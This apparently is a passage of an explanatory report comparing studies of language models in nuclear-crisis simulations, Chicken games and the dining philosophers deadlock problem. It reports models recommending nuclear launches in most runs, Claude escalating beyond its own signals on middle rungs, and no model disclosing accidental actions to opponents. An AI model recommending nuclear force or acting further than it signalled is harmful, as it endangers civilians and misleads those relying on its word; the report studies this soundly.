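In English, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every run, even when its side was going to win anyway. Gemini 3 Flash recommended one in 79% to 93% of runs, depending on the scenario. So a model can give aggressive advice without first making a series of moves. These results and the rise in crashes after promises to swerve also fit the idea that models swerve in Chicken to avoid a crash. But Touchent's prompt presented the decision as an academic game and didn't mention civilians, so the results may be a poor guide to a realistic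 crisis.

### How the agent understands its situation

The language a model reasons in can change its advice even when the payoffs stay the same. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of Touchent's English runs but only 17% of the Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English raised this to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in 37%. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language.

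Assigned roles could have a similar effect. Payne described one leader as cautious and concerned about image, and the other as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Each model played both leaders in much the same style, so the roles probably don't explain the differences between models. They may still have made all three models more aggressive, but Payne ran no games without the roles to test this.

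The roles also complicate Payne's description of Gemini as a "madman" who uses unpredictability as a tool. Several supporting quotations come from games where Gemini played the leader whose briefing already called him unpredictable. Claude also wrote about its unpredictable reputation when it played that leader.

Payne acknowledges that deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, including those about a first strike and the survival of the regime, so GPT-5.2 may have responded to the higher stakes as well as to the lack of time. However, Payne reports that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when nothing enforced the deadline, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

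More realistic prompts produced more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real nuclear-armed states in 76 crisis scenarios written by international relations experts. The models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear force. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

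The models' choices still depended on the details of the prompt. Seven of the eight models chose the nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often after Jensen and colleagues added sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response.

The table compares GPT-5.2 across the four studies.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
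|---|---|---|
| Cobben and colleagues | Advise one side in a Chicken story | Both copies swerved in 97% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a nuclear-armed state in a crisis | Nuclear threat or use in 8% to 23% of answers (range for all eight models) |
| Touchent | Advise a state that expects to win and faces no retaliation | Launch in 93% to 100% of runs |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear-armed state | Tactical nuclear use or higher in 1 of 6 appearances |
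| Payne, deadline | Lead a nuclear-armed state | Tactical nuclear use or higher in 8 of 8 appearances |

In the first three rows, GPT-5.2 gave a single recommendation as an adviser, so the large differences between them must come from the payoffs, the description or the settings of the experiment. Touchent ran GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort. Anyone predicting how an agent will behave in a standoff therefore needs to test it on a close description of that standoff.

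Running a prompt once may not be enough, either. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, all five runs of a prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and at least four agreed 67% of the time. So at most 82% of answers matched the most common answer to their prompt. In Cobben and colleagues' games, the comparable figure for outcomes was 92%, but those models had two options instead of five.

### Advising and acting

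None of these studies varies only whether the model advises or acts. Payne's models acted as leaders, but they also had different payoffs and many more turns than the advisers in the Chicken stories. A cleaner test would use the same stories but tell the model that its answer will take effect immediately.

A model might be more careful if nobody could overrule it, or it might pursue its user's goal more single-mindedly. Touchent's results show only that advising isn't enough to make a model cautious.

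For some decisions, it is more realistic to treat a model as an adviser than as the decision-maker. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But an agent that buys or negotiates for a user may have no one checking each move.

### Reputation, threats and accidents

A standoff with several moves lets each side learn what the other usually does. Payne's models used this information, but it sometimes misled them. In a deadline game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, noting that GPT-5.2 usually did less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

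Claude's signals were reliable mainly when little was at stake. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time on the lower rungs, but on the middle rungs, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. An opponent that trusted Claude because of its early record would often have underestimated how far it would escalate on those middle rungs.

Threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of conditional threats and after 25% of actions at the nuclear level. Unlike messages sent before a one-shot game, these signals reached the opponent only on the following turn, so they couldn't help the two sides agree on who should yield in the current turn.

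One-shot games also leave out accidents. These affected 18 of Payne's 21 games, and only the side that had one knew its action was unintended. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Two agents that both mean to yield could end up in a conflict this way.

### When polite agents stall

In one-shot Chicken, both players can safely yield because the game then ends. In many real standoffs, someone still has to use the disputed resource after both sides yield. If two agents at a single-lane bridge each keep waiting for the other to go first, neither gets across.

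This delay can change the game. Suppose each side gets −2 when both yield, while the other payoffs stay at 1 for going straight alone, −1 for yielding alone and −10 for a crash. Two agents that always yield then get −2 each, which is worse than the −1 either would get by yielding to an agent that always goes straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent goes straight 25% of the time instead of 10%, so they crash in about 6% of games and both wait in about 56%.

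*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested models on the dining philosophers problem, a classic problem about sharing resources that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds one fork and nobody can eat, which is called a *deadlock*.

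Five copies of a model played the philosophers in the dining philosophers problem for up to 30 steps. At each step, a copy could take a fork, release what it held or wait. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted an episode as a deadlock if every fork was in use and nobody could eat, or if the group missed its target number of meals. The table shows the share of episodes counted as deadlocks.

| Agent | All act at once | Agents take turns |
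|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 episodes, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, no model beat random choice when all the agents acted at once. Unlike players in Chicken, these agents shared the goal of maximising the group's meals, so conflicting interests can't explain the failures.

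Agents that take turns can't all grab forks at once, but Claude Opus 4.5 still stalled. In its deadlocked episodes, about 36% of its actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in successful episodes. Most of its other actions were failed attempts to take a fork, and no agent released one. An agent that holds one fork while waiting for another hasn't given anything up, so this isn't pure politeness. Agents would also fail to eat if they all left the forks for each other.

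How often a model swerves wouldn't have predicted this. GPT-5.2 and Opus swerve equally often in the Chicken stories, but GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when the agents took turns.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies for deadlock on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all agents acting at once. One round of messages before each move left the deadlock rate at 87%, and remembering earlier steps made no clear difference. Three rounds of messages produced no deadlocks in 20 episodes, although the true rate could be as high as 16%. The effect of messages in a standoff may therefore depend on whether the agents have time to respond to one another's plans.

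Two simple instructions were equally good at preventing deadlock. One told odd-numbered and even-numbered agents to start with different forks, and the other told agents to wait sometimes before taking a fork. The group ate 0.73 meals per step with the numbering rule but only 0.28 with the waiting rule, presumably because waiting used up turns.

### Whether a yielding agent invites pressure

An opponent who knows that an agent always swerves has a reason to go straight. With Kundu and colleagues' payoffs, the opponent then gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by swerving, and the agent gets −1. After ten such encounters, the agent has lost as much as it would in one crash. If the opponent can practise on the same model, it may learn that the agent swerves before ever meeting it.

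GPT-5.2's games without deadlines seem to show this happening. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a short summary of the crisis simulations, describes GPT-5.2's restraint as "always punished". But the simulation gives territory to whichever side escalates further, so a restrained model would lose to an aggressive opponent even if that opponent had learned nothing about it. The opponents' written reasoning is better evidence, because Claude described GPT-5.2 as a bluffer that backed down and cited this as a reason to press on. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

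When the opponent goes straight, yielding still avoids the worst outcome, because the agent loses 1 instead of 10. The opponent's gain doesn't make yielding a mistake.

This justifies each decision to swerve, but not a policy of always swerving. Suppose the agent goes straight 11% of the time, just above the equilibrium rate, and the opponent knows it. The opponent would average −0.21 by going straight and −0.11 by swerving, so a self-interested opponent swerves. The agent then averages 0.11 instead of the −1 it would get by always swerving.

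The agent averages −1.99 with this policy against an opponent who always goes straight, compared with −1 if it always swerved. Occasional resistance is therefore better than always swerving only if at least 47% of opponents would respond to it.

Opponents must also be able to detect the resistance. An agent that goes straight 11% of the time has about a one-in-ten chance of swerving in 20 encounters in a row, so an opponent could mistake it for one that always yields. In a one-shot encounter, the opponent would need to know the policy in advance.

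The calculation also leaves out other people a crash would hurt. A company might accept a small risk of a failed negotiation to get better terms, but that policy would be much harder to defend for agents controlling vehicles or weapons. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's restraint led to lost territory and four defeats, but none of those games ended in all-out nuclear war.
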